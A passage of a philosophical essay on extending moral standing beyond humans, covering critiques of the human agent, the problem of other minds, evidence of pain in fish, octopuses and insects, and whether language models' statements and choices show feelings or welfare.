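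We can also test the scale by extending it upwards. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* notes that the phrase "full moral status" suggests a maximum, but that some beings could have a higher status than ordinary adult humans. If sophistication raises status from mouse to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human, it should also give higher status to a being as far above us in intelligence as we are above mice. Such a being could then justifiably throw a million of us out of its lifeboat. Accepting this conclusion is at least consistent. But anyone who accepts the scale up to the human level and then treats everyone from there up as equal needs a reason for stopping there, other than the fact that we are at that level.

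### Whether rival views start anywhere else

Critics who object to starting from humans should be able to offer another starting point, but this is difficult. Those who think that being human matters in itself can't offer one. Paul Taylor comes closer, since he wants us to judge each organism by its own good. But he presents his ethics as symmetrical with an ethics of respect for persons, replacing the person as a centre of choice with the organism as a centre of life. Readers who had never respected a person would not understand the respect he asks them to have for a plant.

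Taylor's choice of feature is also open to the selection charge. Schmidtz argues that if biocentrism means valuing only the capacities that all living things share, it is at least as arbitrary and question-begging as the human-centred view it opposes. Taylor could reply that he found a good that every organism has, and did not simply decide to ignore other features. But he wanted a feature that would put all species on a level, and he did not find it by chance. Ferns, mice and humans have few features in common, and none of these favours the mouse over the fern.

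Ecocentrists go further and give moral standing to whole ecosystems, including rocks and rivers. Hayward asks them which natural balances we should preserve, since nature upsets some without our help and human activity may improve others. He thinks their answers always refer back to living beings that depend on the system, or to its beauty or spiritual importance, which are human concerns. An ecocentrist who doesn't notice this may protect the landscapes that humans find beautiful while claiming to take the earth's point of view. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh think people find the relevant properties only after responding to a being, but this approach still begins from how people respond.

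Hayward concludes that human features will inevitably remain the benchmark, and that we can't give meaningful consideration to anything that resembles no aspect of the human case. The second claim is less convincing than the first, because we might gradually discover a new kind of good through its connections with goods we already know, and it might end up quite unlike anything in a human life. Hayward allows that benchmarks may become more subtle. He also denies that a human benchmark must give results that suit humans. Using that benchmark, people may find that an animal's vital interest comes before a trivial interest of their own.

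The Routleys had made a related point about the argument that all values must serve human interests because humans do the valuing. They compared it with the familiar argument that people always act for their own advantage because they always act on their own preferences. The preferences are their own, but a person or a group can prefer that someone else benefit. Their example is a conservationist who works to protect a wilderness he never expects to see. If someone insists that he must have an interest in knowing that it exists, then "interest" covers anything a person happens to value, and the claim that humans always follow their interests no longer implies that they look after themselves.

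## Does extending standing leave the human agent unchanged?

The Routleys' conservationist works for a wilderness he never expects to see, so it would be odd to call him selfish. He may still think of himself as a rational individual, quite separate from the wilderness, who has inspected it and found it worth saving. Several critics think this picture of the agent is a large part of the problem, and that extensionists leave it alone. Their criticism runs:

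1. Extensionists ask which beings moral agents owe duties to, and they lengthen the list.
2. They take for granted an agent who is rational, self-contained and entitled to draw up the list.
3. People have used the same picture of themselves to justify treating everything else as a resource.
4. So extensionists leave in place part of what caused the exclusion they want to end.

Someone could accept all this and still agree that every being on the extensionist's list has moral standing. The philosopher Robert Kirkman says one could describe mainstream environmental ethics as "an obsession with moral patients". He recommends thinking harder about agents as beings who are both free and causally bound up with the natural world.

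### Enlarging egoism

Goodpaster made an early version of the charge in *From Egoism to Environmentalism* (1979), a year after he had argued that every living thing deserves moral consideration. He thought that modern moral philosophers tend to begin with a self-interested individual and bring in everyone else by generalising. Roughly, I am certain that my own interests matter, and when asked why, I name something about myself, such as my capacity to suffer. I then have to admit that anyone else with that capacity matters too. A person who reasons like this can extend moral standing to dogs, trees and rivers while still using themselves as the reference point, and Goodpaster doubted that this extension would amount to an environmental ethic.

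Goodpaster returned to the subject in *Moral Consideration and the Environment* (1993), which describes the emergence of conscience as "a kind of Copernican Revolution", after which the person deciding is no longer at the centre. He also borrows an idea from the Victorian philosopher F. H. Bradley, who held that communities make individuals what they are. On this view, some duties come from belonging to a community, and surveying everyone's interests won't reveal them. Suppose a company wants to dam a river, and a woman whose family has always lived beside it has to vote on the plan. She could weigh the interests of everyone with a stake in the result, including the trout. Goodpaster thinks she should also ask what she owes the valley as a member of it, as she owes things to her family. He doesn't want this question to replace the weighing of interests, because loyalty to a group can become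 a tyranny too.

This is a reasonable complaint about what extensionists leave out, but "egoism" is the wrong name for their position. An egoist thinks that only his own interests give him reasons to act. Someone who concludes that a stray dog's pain counts as much as her own is not an egoist, even if she reasoned from her own pain. *Get Over Your Self* (Kleszyk, 2015) uses the phrase "universal egoism" for theories that grant value only to whatever shares the defining features of a moral "self". That is an objection to using the self as a standard, and it doesn't show that people who hold these theories put themselves first.

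Plumwood's version is the best known. Aaltola quotes her as saying that an ethic of similarity is "an enlargement and an extension of egoism", because it recognises others only by incorporating them into the self. Plumwood did bring this charge against extensionists, but the quoted words come from her criticism of deep ecologists, whom they fit much better. Some followers of deep ecology, a movement founded by the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess, want people to widen their sense of self until it includes the rest of nature. The Australian activist John Seed, for instance, described how he stopped thinking that he was protecting the rainforest and came to think that he was part of the rainforest protecting itself. Plumwood worried that someone who believes this may mistake his own wishes for the forest's. Regan's view carries little or none of this risk, since he holds that a pig matters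 because its life goes well or badly for the pig itself.

Deep ecologists set out to change the human agent far more than Singer or Regan did, but critics argued that their work kept the old idea of the agent. In *Old Orders for New*, the literary theorist Cary Wolfe (1997) cites Tim Luke's argument that deep ecologists never overcame the modern ideal of the sovereign individual and only made it "an equal entitlement" of everything in nature.

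### Humans as ecological beings

In *Environmental Culture* (2002), Plumwood proposed an alternative with two tasks, understanding humans in ecological terms and understanding other beings in ethical terms. Extensionists work on the second, but Plumwood thought the first was just as urgent because people in the West had learned to identify themselves with their reason and to treat bodies, soil and weather as a background that needed no care.

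Her account of the crocodile attack explains what she meant. She recalled that as the animal seized her, part of her refused to believe it, because she was a person and the crocodile was making a mistake in treating her as food. She later decided that the mistake was hers. Humans are food for other animals but also much more than food, and she thought the same was true of every other edible creature.

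Goodpaster mentions a *New Yorker* cartoon that makes a similar point. A company president looks at a pipe pouring his factory's waste into a river and says, "So that's where it goes!" He had never thought of himself as living upstream from anybody. Persuading him that trout have moral standing would do little to protect them if he still never considered where his waste went.

Seeing himself as part of the river's life wouldn't necessarily make the president care about the trout. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson, whom Wolfe quotes, warned that an organism that destroys its environment destroys itself. If the president drinks from the river, he has an excellent but purely selfish reason to clean it up. If he drinks from a spring further up the hill, he may not have even that reason. To conclude that he owes the trout anything, Plumwood needs her second task as well as her first, and the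 second is the extensionist's task, though she would carry it out without a single criterion.

Aldo Leopold, an American conservationist, attempted both in his "land ethic" of 1949. He wanted it to change the human role from "conqueror of the land community to plain member and citizen of it". Callicott, in *The land ethic*, traces the idea to Darwin, who thought that moral feelings arose among social animals that could not survive alone. As clans merged into tribes and tribes into nations, people came to feel obligations towards more of their fellows. Ecologists then discovered that humans also live in a community with soils, waters, plants and animals, and Leopold expected obligations to follow. The agent in this account has a conscience only because his ancestors depended on each other, so he is much less self-contained than the agent the critics describe.

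The human agent's powers, though, have changed less than his description of himself. When white-tailed deer become too numerous for a forest, conservationists shoot some of them, and the land ethic supports this. Callicott reports that critics asked about *Homo sapiens*, whose six billion members were doing far more damage than the deer. One of them, William Aiken, concluded that the land ethic would require humans to eliminate 90 per cent of their own number. Callicott answers, in a passage that Goodpaster quotes, that duties to the land add to our older duties to human beings and do not cancel them. Nobody would want a different answer, but it lets humans kill other members of the community to control their numbers while exempting their own species, a power that a plain citizen would not have.

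### The subject who grants rights

A more radical criticism comes from the French philosopher Jacques Derrida and writers who have taken up his work, including Wolfe and Matthew Calarco. They say that animal rights theorists keep "the humanist subject", by which they mean a picture of the human being as the author of his own thoughts and actions, able to step back from everything that influences him and judge it.

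The French philosopher Luc Ferry, whose book Wolfe reviewed in 1997, defends almost exactly this picture. Ferry holds that animals follow instinct, while humans can distance themselves from any interest or habit. He considers this freedom the source of human dignity and complains that Singer overlooks it. Wolfe replies that Ferry exaggerates both the hold of instinct on animals and the freedom of humans, since research on animal behaviour has found degrees of free choice in many species, and humans are far more subject to their bodies and circumstances than Ferry allows. Wolfe also observes that Singer's theory comes from utilitarianism and Regan's from Kant, two branches of the same liberal tradition.

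In a 2009 essay on the academic study of animals, Wolfe argues that liberals are good at extending consideration to one excluded group after another without questioning "the schema of the human" who does the extending. He doesn't reject the values behind this, such as kindness to the weak, but he thinks the humanist's way of thinking undermines them.

According to Turner in *Critical Companions*, Derrida sympathized with animal rights campaigns but was troubled that they leave Descartes's idea of the subject unchanged and rank species by how near they come to it. Descartes thought that humans respond to what happens around them, while animals merely react, as a clock does. An extensionist will want to count chimpanzees, and perhaps pigs, among those who respond. Derrida also wanted people to ask whether humans respond as freely as they suppose. Turner gives the example of students new to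 the topic, who tend to say "But surely animals can't…" so automatically that it looks very like a reaction.

Derrida found another approach in Bentham's question about whether animals can suffer. Reasoning and talking are powers, while suffering is something a being undergoes and is closer to a lack of power. Bentham's question is therefore about a weakness that humans share with animals, as they share mortality. Wolfe adds a second human weakness that Derrida stressed. People think in languages that they did not design and that existed before they were born, so the concepts they use to judge other beings are never entirely their own.

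This is harsh on Singer, who built his theory on the same question from Bentham. Wolfe says that Singer and Regan recognise animals because of the agency or capabilities they share with us. That is partly true of Regan, whose subjects of a life have beliefs and expectations, and true of what Singer says about killing, but not of what he says about pain. A person can think that a burned dog matters because it is helpless and hurting without holding any view about whether she is the author of her own thoughts.

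Calarco applies the criticism to law and diet. Wolfe cites his argument that political and legal institutions have human-centred limits built into them, which campaigners reproduce when they use these institutions. In *Deconstruction is not vegetarianism*, Calarco (2004) examines an interview in which Derrida connected the Western idea of the subject with eating meat and asked who, in countries like his, could hope to become head of state after publicly declaring himself a vegetarian. Calarco argues that deconstruction, Derrida's way of taking apart oppositions such as human and animal, should not be identified with vegetarianism, and that the existing arguments for vegetarianism need taking apart too.

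Wolfe's position is awkward because he calls critical self-reflection a hallmark of humanism and then asks scholars to reflect critically on their assumptions about themselves. He can say that his kind of reflection ends in admitting limits, while the humanist's ends in confidence. But it is still something only humans do, and it keeps them talking about humans. Derrida's book on animals begins with his cat looking at him as he stood naked in the bathroom one morning. By his own account, the cat had come in asking for breakfast, but he dwells on his embarrassment. Donna Haraway, a theorist trained as a biologist, complained that he never became curious about what the cat might be doing.

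### What Singer and Regan ask of people

Anyone who did what Singer and Regan recommend would change considerably. Regan wanted to abolish commercial animal farming, hunting and trapping for sport or profit, and the use of animals in science. Singer asks his readers to stop eating the products of factory farms and, when deciding what is right, to give the interests of a stranger's pig the same weight as the similar interests of their own children. Both also take away people's privilege of counting for more because they are human.

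Neither Singer nor Regan asks for the "benevolence" with which, Derrida says, man recognises the animal. This counts against a reply the critics could make, that humans may generously give up a great deal and still be the ones who grant standing. In the preface to *Animal Liberation*, Singer recalls having tea with a woman who told him how much she loved animals while she ate a ham sandwich. He explained that he and his wife were not especially fond of animals and had no pets, and that they simply wanted people to treat animals as the independent sentient beings they are. Wolfe likewise insists that taking his subject seriously has nothing to do with whether you like animals.

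Regan's language of rights goes further, because it changes how a man understands himself as well as what he eats. If a pig has a right not to be killed for food, a man who spares it is no more generous than one who pays a debt. He had thought of himself as an owner who might choose to be kind, and now has to see himself as someone who was about to take what wasn't his.

Finding likenesses can also make people more modest. Aaltola thinks that people who spend long enough with animals to find a common language may become "less pompous about humanity". Her example, which she admits is extreme, is Dian Fossey, who studied mountain gorillas for so long that she began to talk of becoming one. If Aaltola is right, the search for similarity can change the human agent in some of the ways that Plumwood and Derrida thought it would prevent.

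Still, a person could follow Singer in every detail while seeing herself as a detached intellect surveying the suffering of lesser creatures. Singer's distrust of personal attachments may even encourage this self-image.

### Korsgaard's argument from the agent

Korsgaard's *Fellow Creatures* is a better answer to the critics, because her argument begins with the agent and what she must think about herself in order to act. Imagine a woman walking home through sleet with her dog. She is very cold, and she wants to get into a warm kitchen. Adapted to her case, the argument runs:

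1. In heading for the kitchen, she treats getting warm as worth doing. She expects other people to see a reason not to lock her out, and perhaps a reason to open the door.
2. Getting warm is good only because it is good *for her*. Warm kitchens have no value apart from the creatures they warm.
3. So she treats what is good for her as something that matters, full stop. In Kant's terms, she claims to be an end in herself.
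4. Warmth is good for her because she is an animal that suffers in the cold. Her ability to reason has nothing to do with it.
5. So she makes this claim for herself as an animal, a being for whom things can go well or badly.
6. The dog is also such a being.
7. So she cannot consistently deny that what is good for the dog matters too.

Kant accepted something like the first three steps but thought they applied only to rational beings. Korsgaard says he failed to distinguish two ways of being an end in oneself. One is to be able to make moral laws with others, which the dog can't do. The other is to be a creature whose good the laws must respect, and the woman claims this standing for herself whenever she looks for shelter, food or rest.

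The conclusion is close to that of the shared-feature argument, and step 7 relies on consistency in much the same way. But where MacClellan used a thought experiment to get the premise that the woman matters, Korsgaard thinks the woman has already committed herself to it just by acting. On this view, if she shuts the dog out and says its cold doesn't count, she is at odds with what she assumed about herself a minute earlier.

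A more traditional Kantian might object to step 4 on the grounds that warmth becomes good when a rational being chooses it, so the dog's warmth, which no rational being has chosen for itself, is not good in the same way. This seems backwards. The woman decides to escape the cold because it is bad for her, and it was bad for her before she had thought about it.

Humean constructivists have a more serious objection, to steps 1 and 3. Like Korsgaard, they think values come from creatures who value things and do not exist independently of them. Korsgaard believes that valuing anything at all brings some commitments with it. Sharon Street, the best-known Humean constructivist, believes a person's reasons depend entirely on what that person already happens to value. On Street's view, the woman can want to be warm and push past anybody who blocks the door without supposing that her being warm matters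 to anyone else or ought to. Street accepts that an imaginary Caligula who valued only torturing people, and whose values were perfectly coherent, would be making no mistake about his reasons.

Street also doubts the question that leads to step 3. Korsgaard imagines the woman stepping back from her desires and asking what makes her ends worth pursuing at all. Korsgaard's answer is that the woman herself matters. Street argues that if the woman steps back from *everything* she values, she has nothing left to judge an answer by. If she keeps some of her values, she can judge her ends by those without appealing to her own importance.

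Korsgaard has long held that reasons are public. When the woman calls through the door that she is freezing, she offers this to the person inside as a reason, and would be offended if he answered, "That's a reason for you, not for me." Most people would be offended too, so they have accepted step 1, and the rest of the argument applies to them. But the coherent Caligula would not be offended. He would just break a window. So I think Street is right that acting does not by itself commit everyone to the conclusion, and that Korsgaard loses the advantage that made her argument look stronger than its rivals. Her argument still applies to anyone who thinks their own discomfort gives other people a reason, which is nearly everyone.

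If the argument works for people who supposed that they mattered because of their reason, it changes what they think is valuable in themselves. They discover that for most of the day they have been claiming to matter as animals. Like Williams, Korsgaard thinks that things can be important only *to* somebody, but she uses this to deny that a woman matters more than her dog. Derrida and Wolfe would nonetheless recognise the lawmaker in her theory, since humans make the moral laws that protect other animals.

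### Conduct, self-understanding and authority

Critics who say that the agent is unchanged may mean her conduct, her understanding of herself, or her authority to judge who counts. Each theory changes some of these more than others.

| | Conduct | Self-understanding | Authority to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer and Regan | Changes a great deal | Loses the privilege of being human | Stays with humans |
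| Plumwood | Changes case by case | Dependent on other life, and edible | Humans judge with less confidence |
| Callicott | Changes towards the land | A member of the land community | Stays with humans |
| Derrida and Wolfe | Mostly left open | Changes a great deal | Questioned, but not replaced |
| Korsgaard | Changes a great deal | Matters as an animal | Stays with humans, who make the laws |

Conduct is the most important column for the animals. A pig farmer who has read Derrida and doubts that he is the author of his own thoughts might still keep his sows in crates too narrow to turn round in. His neighbour, who believes that God made man the lord of creation, might let her pigs root about in a wood because she thinks a lord ought to be decent. Her self-understanding is everything the critics deplore, but her pigs are better off than his. The critics may be right that her way of thinking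 does more harm than good over centuries, but that is a claim about history, and the way she treats her pigs is some evidence against it.

The last column changes least because humans can't avoid part of the judge's role. They can, however, let animals correct them. In 1965 a British government committee on farm animals advised against fine wire mesh floors in hens' cages, presumably because the mesh looked uncomfortable. When researchers later gave hens a choice, the hens preferred it to the heavier mesh the committee had favoured. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka build a political theory on this sort of evidence. They propose that domesticated animals should be citizens. Under their proposal, people who know the animals well would learn from their behaviour what they want, and represent those wants when the community makes its rules.

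This takes some authority away from human judges, who can no longer settle what is good for a hen by imagining the wire under their own feet. They keep most of it, though, because the researchers decided which floors to offer, and the hens had no way to show that they would rather not be in a cage.

### A fault or a limit

Leaving the agent unchanged undermines the argument for extension only if the argument relies on the questionable picture of the agent. The shared-feature argument requires someone who can recognise a reason and apply it consistently, but she need not be self-contained, free of her body, or the inventor of her own concepts. A mathematician's vanity doesn't make his proof invalid, and the woman in the sleet can likewise work out that it matters that her dog is cold, even if she thinks far too highly of herself.

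Her opinion of herself might lead her to choose the wrong premises, which is the concern behind the selection and measurement charges. Any such mistake would be in premise 1 or premise 3. The fact that a self-satisfied person made the argument gives us a reason to check those premises, but it doesn't show whether they are wrong.

Line 3 of the critics' argument also needs some care. Descartes and Kant did use a flattering picture of human reason to exclude animals, so they are good examples for the critics. But much of what people do to animals has no such theory behind it. The company president dumps waste because it is cheap, and many people eat chicken because they like it. Changing their views about the autonomy of the subject might not change either habit.

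For the most part, then, extensionists leave the agent unchanged because their project is limited in scope. They ask who matters, and a correct answer can leave open what sort of people we should be and what we owe to places we belong to. This becomes a fault when someone treats the list of who matters as the whole of ethics. Goodpaster, who had spent years defending one such list, came to think that philosophers often supposed their environmental ethic was more or less finished once they had settled which beings deserve consideration. The president at the pipe could agree with every word of Goodpaster's 1978 article and still have to find out where his waste goes, decide how much the trout's interests count against his workers' jobs, and pay for the filter.

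## How far the analogy reaches: fish, octopuses, insects and AI systems

Before the company president can weigh the trout's interests, he needs to know whether trout feel anything. He can't observe feelings directly in trout or in his workers, though nobody has ever asked him to prove that his workers feel pain. The traditional explanation of how he knows they do starts from his knowledge of himself.

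### Knowing one mind directly

John Stuart Mill explained in 1865 how a person infers that someone else is in pain. A man who cuts his hand can observe the injury, then the pain, then what the pain makes him do. When a woman cuts her hand, he observes the injury and her cry but not the pain in between. Her body is like his and she behaves as he does, so he concludes that she is in pain too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* gives three standard objections. The first is that nobody can check the conclusion. A geologist who predicts oil by analogy can drill for it, but the man cannot feel the woman's pain, because any pain he felt would be his own. The second is that he is generalising from one case, which Philosophy Talk's *The Problem of Other Minds* compares to noticing a box of Kleenex on the front seat of one car and concluding that the other cars on the freeway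 have one.

The third objection comes from Norman Malcolm, who followed Wittgenstein. He thought Mill was wrong to suppose that people learn what pain is from their own case alone, because someone who attached the word to a purely private sensation could never tell whether he was using it correctly. If Malcolm is right, crying out and nursing a wound are part of how we learn what "pain" means, and not just evidence of something hidden. This may help the case for attributing pain to dogs, whose yelps are much like our cries, but it helps less with octopuses, because hardly anyone learned the word from how they behave.

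Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, shows that a single case can be enough to support an inference, contrary to what the second objection assumes. A man who has a navel can reasonably infer that other people have one, but if he owns a purple bow tie, he shouldn't infer that they own one too. He has one case each time, but he also knows other relevant facts about navels, for instance that every human develops attached to an umbilical cord. Sober concludes that we can't learn anything about another mind from its likeness to ours without a background assumption that connects the shared trait with experience.

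The philosopher Alec Hyslop thinks we should argue that like causes have like effects, rather than that like behaviour must have like causes, because someone else's behaviour might have a purely physical cause. If damaged tissue, nerve signals and certain brain activity cause one person's pain, the same events will probably cause pain in another person. The inference is therefore stronger when two beings share more of these causes, and weaker when they differ in something that might be one of them. But nobody knows exactly which features of brain activity cause pain.

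Robert Pargetter wanted to do without the analogy. He argued that we should believe in other minds, as physicists believe in electrons, because they best explain what we observe. This approach suits other species better than analogy does, since an animal's behaviour may need explaining even if it is nothing like ours. But Andrew Melnyk replied that outward behaviour isn't enough evidence without what we know from our own case. Someone who had never felt anything would probably not think of pain as an explanation.

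### What shared ancestry adds

A dog and a human both limp on an injured leg. The human limps because of pain. The dog might too, or it might have some mechanism that produces limping without any feeling. Sober sets out an argument, also used by the primatologist Frans de Waal, for attributing the dog's limp to pain. If both limp because of pain, a single change in a common ancestor could account for it, whereas a different mechanism in the dog would require at least two changes. Biologists who reconstruct family trees generally prefer the hypothesis that requires the fewest changes, which in this case is that the dog is in pain.

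This reasoning works only if the behaviour came from a common ancestor. If it evolved twice, both hypotheses require two changes and the rule favours neither. Some ants, for example, raid other colonies and carry off the young to work for them, which biologists have called slave-making, but nobody infers that the ants think like human slaveholders. Sober adds that the argument also loses its force if different physical states produce the behaviour in the two species. In both situations, the rule leaves the question open rather than counting against the animal.

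Many psychologists have preferred a stricter rule. In the 1890s C. Lloyd Morgan advised them never to credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain what it did. Sober observes that this "canon" protects only against seeing a mind that isn't there. It makes overlooking a real mind more likely, and a rule that encouraged people to see minds everywhere could similarly protect against that mistake.

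### A dog, an octopus and a language model

A language model is a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The table compares a language model with two animals.

| | Dog | Octopus | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestry | Shared an ancestor with us roughly 90 million years ago | Shared an ancestor with us more than 500 million years ago | None; engineers built it |
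| Nervous system | Same general plan as ours, with a cortex | About 500 million neurons, most of them in the arms | None; a network of numbers running on computer chips |
| Behaviour | Limps, guards a wound, moves more freely after a painkiller | Tends a wound, avoids the place where it was hurt | Has no body to injure, but can choose between tasks |
| Speech | Understands some words | None | Fluent, including about feelings |

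For the dog, the first three rows support each other. It inherited its nerves and its tendency to limp when hurt from ancestors it shares with us, and the drugs that relieve our pain seem to relieve its pain too. It can't talk, but that hardly matters, because a human baby can't either.

The octopus is a harder case because its last common ancestor with us was probably a small, simple, worm-like animal. Its more complicated behaviour must therefore have evolved separately, and its nervous system is organised quite differently, so Sober's rule gives no guidance. But in 2021 the biologist Robyn Crook published an experiment that is difficult to explain without pain. She injected dilute acid into octopuses' arms and found that they later avoided the chamber where they had felt its effects, even if they had preferred it before. They also came to prefer a chamber where a local anaesthetic had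 taken effect, while octopuses that had not received acid did not. A simple reflex could explain why an animal pulls its arm away, but not why it seeks out the place where it found relief.

Different animals can evolve the same ability separately. Octopuses and humans both see with eyes that have a lens and a retina, though those eyes evolved independently. The capacity for pain may also have evolved separately in both, but we can test an octopus's eyesight much more directly than its pain.

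Language models speak as we do, which octopuses and other animals don't, but they lack the evolutionary origins that animals share with us. Pasandi and Pasandi say that we infer animals' inner states from evolutionary kinship and similar nerves, and that this route "collapses entirely" for artificial systems. Their claim is a little too strong, because someone could still compare how brains and machines organise information. In 2023 Patrick Butlin and colleagues did this by checking AI systems for features that leading scientific theories associate with consciousness. They concluded that no system of the time was a strong candidate but that future ones could be. The reliability of their list depends on the theories, which scientists developed mostly by studying humans and other mammals.

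### Whether fish need a cortex

Trout are vertebrates like us, so they are much closer to us than octopuses are. In 2003 Lynne Sneddon and colleagues injected bee venom or acid into the lips of rainbow trout. These trout took about three hours to start feeding again, while fish injected with salt water took less than an hour and a half. Some of them also rocked from side to side or rubbed their lips on the gravel. In a later experiment, zebrafish normally preferred a tank with plants and a view of other fish to a bare one, but after being given acid they moved to the bare tank, which had painkiller in the water.

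In 2016 the neuroscientist Brian Key argued that fish feel nothing. He reasoned that human pain depends on the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, because damage to particular parts of it can remove particular aspects of pain. He concluded that fish react to injury without feeling it, since they have no cortex or anything with the right internal structure to serve the same function. The journal that published his paper also published dozens of responses, most of which disagreed with him.

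One problem is the step from what humans need to feel pain to what every animal needs. Humans suffocate when their lungs fail, but trout get their oxygen through gills. Likewise, mammals could produce pain with the cortex and fish with some other part of the brain. Key's critics used vision as an example. People who lose their visual cortex go blind, yet fish, which have no visual cortex, can catch flies. Key's side can reply that a fish might respond to light without any visual *experience*, as some people with this kind of brain damage do when they correctly point to objects they say they can't see. The lung analogy has a similar limit, because we can measure the oxygen in a trout's blood but have no comparable way to measure its pain.

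Some evidence from humans also counts against Key's view. The neuroscientist Björn Merker has described children born with almost no cortex who smile, laugh and fuss, and who prefer particular people and tunes. This doesn't prove that they are conscious, and many of them have some cortical tissue left. But Key's test, applied strictly, implies that these children feel nothing, and few people would say so with much confidence.

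Unlike most people who say that fish have no feelings, Key seriously tried to connect pain with its causes. His argument would be convincing if we knew that only a cortex could do what the cortex does in human pain. So far, we know only that trout lack a cortex and that they behave in several ways as an animal in pain would.

### An inflated picture of human thought

Another mistake is to compare animals with humans as we like to imagine ourselves. The philosopher Cameron Buckner named this "anthropofabulation" in 2013, combining "anthropocentrism" with "confabulation", the psychologists' word for making up an explanation for one's actions and believing it.

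Researchers found, for example, that a low-ranking chimpanzee will go for food that a dominant one can't see and leave food that the dominant one can see. This suggests that it understands what the other sees. Sceptics answered that it might only be following a rule about which way the other is facing, and some wanted proof that it could understand minds without relying on any such visible cue. But people rely on visible cues too. When a dinner guest notices her host glancing at the clock and concludes that he wants her to leave, she relies on the direction of his eyes, and we still accept that she is thinking about what he wants.

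In a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, and people tended to choose the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about the knit or the feel of the fabric. If a chimpanzee had done the same, researchers would have recorded a bias towards the right-hand side and given it no credit for judging fabric. A fair comparison would apply the same standard to the shoppers.

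Buckner argues that researchers should study humans as closely as they study animals and apply the same requirements to both. Humans would still be the standard of comparison, though a more accurate one. The argument also concerns intelligence more than feeling, and a trout that failed every test of understanding other minds could still feel pain.

### Looking for markers

Since no single test settles whether an animal feels pain, some researchers look for several markers at once. In 2021 a team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch reported to the British government on octopuses, crabs and their relatives, using eight criteria. Four concern the body and how drugs affect it:

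1. The animal has receptors that respond to harmful stimuli.
2. It has brain regions that bring together information from different sources.
3. Nerves connect the receptors to those regions.
4. Painkillers or anaesthetics change how it responds to injury.

The other four concern behaviour:

5. It weighs the harm against possible rewards.
6. It tends or guards the injured part of its body.
7. It learns about the harm in ways that go beyond getting used to it or becoming more sensitive.
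8. It values a painkiller when it is injured.

Birch's team did not treat any one criterion as proof. They judged the evidence very strong for octopuses, mainly because octopuses met nearly all of the eight criteria, and strong for true crabs. Parliament then included both groups in its animal sentience law of 2022.

Insects show why it helps to use several markers. For years, scientists cited locusts that went on feeding while a mantis ate them, and beetles that kept walking on crushed legs, as signs that insects feel no pain. In 2022, researchers offered bumblebees a choice between heated and unheated feeders. The bees avoided the heated feeders when all the syrup was equally sweet, but put up with the heat when the heated feeders were sweeter, so they met the fifth criterion. In later work, bees groomed an antenna that a hot probe had touched. The locusts' behavior is still some evidence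 against pain in locusts, though soldiers have also kept fighting without noticing a serious wound, and it is much weaker evidence about bees.

The method makes the human standard less strict, since a being can qualify without a cortex, a face or a voice, and even if it lacks several of the markers. But the markers are still based on pain in humans and other mammals. Scientists test whether painkillers affect an animal because painkillers work on us, and an animal whose pain depended on different chemistry would fail that test however much pain it felt. The circularity charge therefore applies to measurement too, and adding more markers from the same source reduces the problem without removing it.

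The philosopher Kristin Andrews has objected to the method for a related reason. She points out that a nematode worm with 302 neurons already meets several of the usual markers, and that researchers who find this absurd tend to require further markers. She proposes that scientists start by assuming that all animals are conscious and study what their consciousness is like, rather than first testing whether each species has any. This would let them discover kinds of experience that no human checklist includes. But an assumption adopted for research is not evidence, and a farmer deciding whether to spray aphids needs to know how likely they are to suffer. Birch would recommend precautions in proportion to the evidence, and weighing that evidence requires something like markers.

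### Talk about feelings

People who write about the moral standing of AI systems often mention animals. Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, searched 270 works on the subject and found the word "animals" in 216 (80 per cent), though some of these may mention animals only in passing, since this was a keyword search. Harris also reports mixed views on whether the comparison helps. It supports the moral claim that if an AI system could suffer, its suffering would count for the same reason that a dog's does. It is much less useful for finding out whether the system suffers, because the evidence for AI systems is so different from the evidence for animals.

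In 1960 the philosopher Michael Scriven, whom Harris quotes, proposed teaching a robot English, teaching it not to lie, and then asking whether it has feelings. He thought the first robot to answer "Yes" would qualify as a person. That answer might have been impressive from a robot that had learned English without learning how people describe their feelings. But developers train language models on novels, diaries and medical forums in which millions of people describe what hurts, so a model's "Yes" may only reflect how people write about themselves.

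A parrot that has lived for years with an old man who complains about his back every morning might learn to say, "My back is killing me." The parrot is repeating what it heard, so the sentence is almost no evidence about its own back. It may well have a bad back, and we could find out by watching whether it flinches when someone touches it. A language model's statement that it is sad is weak evidence for the same reason, though it doesn't count against sadness either. For the model, we also have no independent sign like the flinch to check the statement against.

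A language model's output depends heavily on its prompt. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) describes two outputs from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. In 2020, philosophers gave GPT-3 the essays they had written about it, and it produced a reply stating that it was not conscious and could not feel pain. A year later, Schwitzgebel and a colleague gave it a draft about robots that people might come to believe were conscious, and it produced a passage about how hard it would become to deny that such machines are conscious. Later models write much better, but their output still depends on the prompt. In 2025, the research group Eleos AI interviewed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 before its release and found that its statements about its own experience shifted with the assumptions in the questions.

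An AI system's denial that it has feelings proves no more than a claim to have them, because developers can train a model to produce that denial whether or not it has feelings.

### Measuring welfare in language models

Researchers have therefore begun to compare what models say with what they do. *New experimental paper on LLM welfare* describes a study in which researchers asked language models which topics they preferred, then let them move through a virtual environment or choose what to talk about. They added penalties and rewards, and gave the models differently worded versions of a questionnaire about autonomy and purpose in life. The models' stated preferences matched their choices fairly reliably, and the researchers suggest that preference satisfaction could in principle be used to measure welfare in some current systems.

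The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* reports several independent measures of "functional wellbeing" that agree more closely as models get larger. It also reports a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones. The models try to end the bad ones when given the chance. The Center says today's systems are "not necessarily conscious" but behave as though they have wellbeing.

In an animal, this kind of agreement between measures would be good evidence of a preference. If a hen avoids a wire floor, calls in distress on it and will push through a heavy door to get away from it, the simplest explanation is that she dislikes the floor. The same agreement is less convincing in a language model, because people who write that they hate an activity usually also write about avoiding it, and a model that has learned from their writing could reproduce both.

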